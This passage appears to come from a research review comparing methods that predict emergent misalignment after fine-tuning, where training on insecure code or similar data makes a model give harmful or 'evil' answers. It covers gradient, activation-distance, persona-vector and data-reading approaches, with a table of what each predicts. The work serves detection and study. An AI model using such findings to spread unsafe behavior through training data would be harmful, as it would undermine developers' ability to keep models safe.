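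A model with fixed features could produce similar lines. In the two-prompt example, the unrelated prompt's log-odds always rise half as much as the training prompt's, which gives a straight line on a log-odds scale. The log-odds and probit scales have similar shapes except at very high and very low rates. The gradient inner product is also a sum over the trained layers, so training different layers could change the slope even if the features stayed fixed. Gradients at the starting weights might be enough to calculate the slope, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't compute any.

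The last layers seem to spread unsafe behavior the least. This is another reason to suspect that Reddy and colleagues missed part of the link between insecure code and harmful answers by using only the last four blocks. This explanation is uncertain, because training the last layers alone differs from measuring their contribution when all layers train together.

### Different targets, different tests

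No published test appears to rank all these methods on the same models and data. Their scores can't be compared directly, because each method predicts something different and is tested on different new cases.

| Method | Needs, besides the starting model and the data | Predicts | New cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-step gradient (Nadaf) | Misaligned and aligned answers to each question | Change in each question's margin | Later steps of training on two code datasets |
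| Activation distance (Li and colleagues) | Test questions | Which questions draw evil answers | 12 fine-tuned models |
| Activation regression (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores from a model fine-tuned on the same data | Harmlessness score for each question | New questions for the same fine-tuned model |
| Persona projection (Kowal and colleagues) | A persona vector | Which examples strengthen a trait | Models retrained on filtered data |
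| Reading the data (Chen and colleagues) | Results from other models and datasets | Whether a named failure increases | New models and new datasets |
| Probit line (Mukherjee and colleagues) | The rate inside the training domain, and other models' results | Rate in another domain | New models |

The evidence for choosing between datasets by reading the data is better than the evidence for choosing by gradients. Chen and colleagues tested their system on new models and new datasets at the same time. Nadaf's gradient measure ranked harmless chat above insecure code. SafeTulu shows that gradients can find harmful examples within one large dataset, but that is a different task from choosing between datasets.

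The comparison is closer for ranking questions. Distance requires no sample answers, so a developer can apply it to thousands of ordinary prompts, including ones nobody suspects. It may be a good way to decide where to look after fine-tuning. A gradient requires sample answers but also reflects the training replies. Whether that makes it more accurate in practice is unknown, and Li and colleagues leave a comparison with gradient-based measures to future work.
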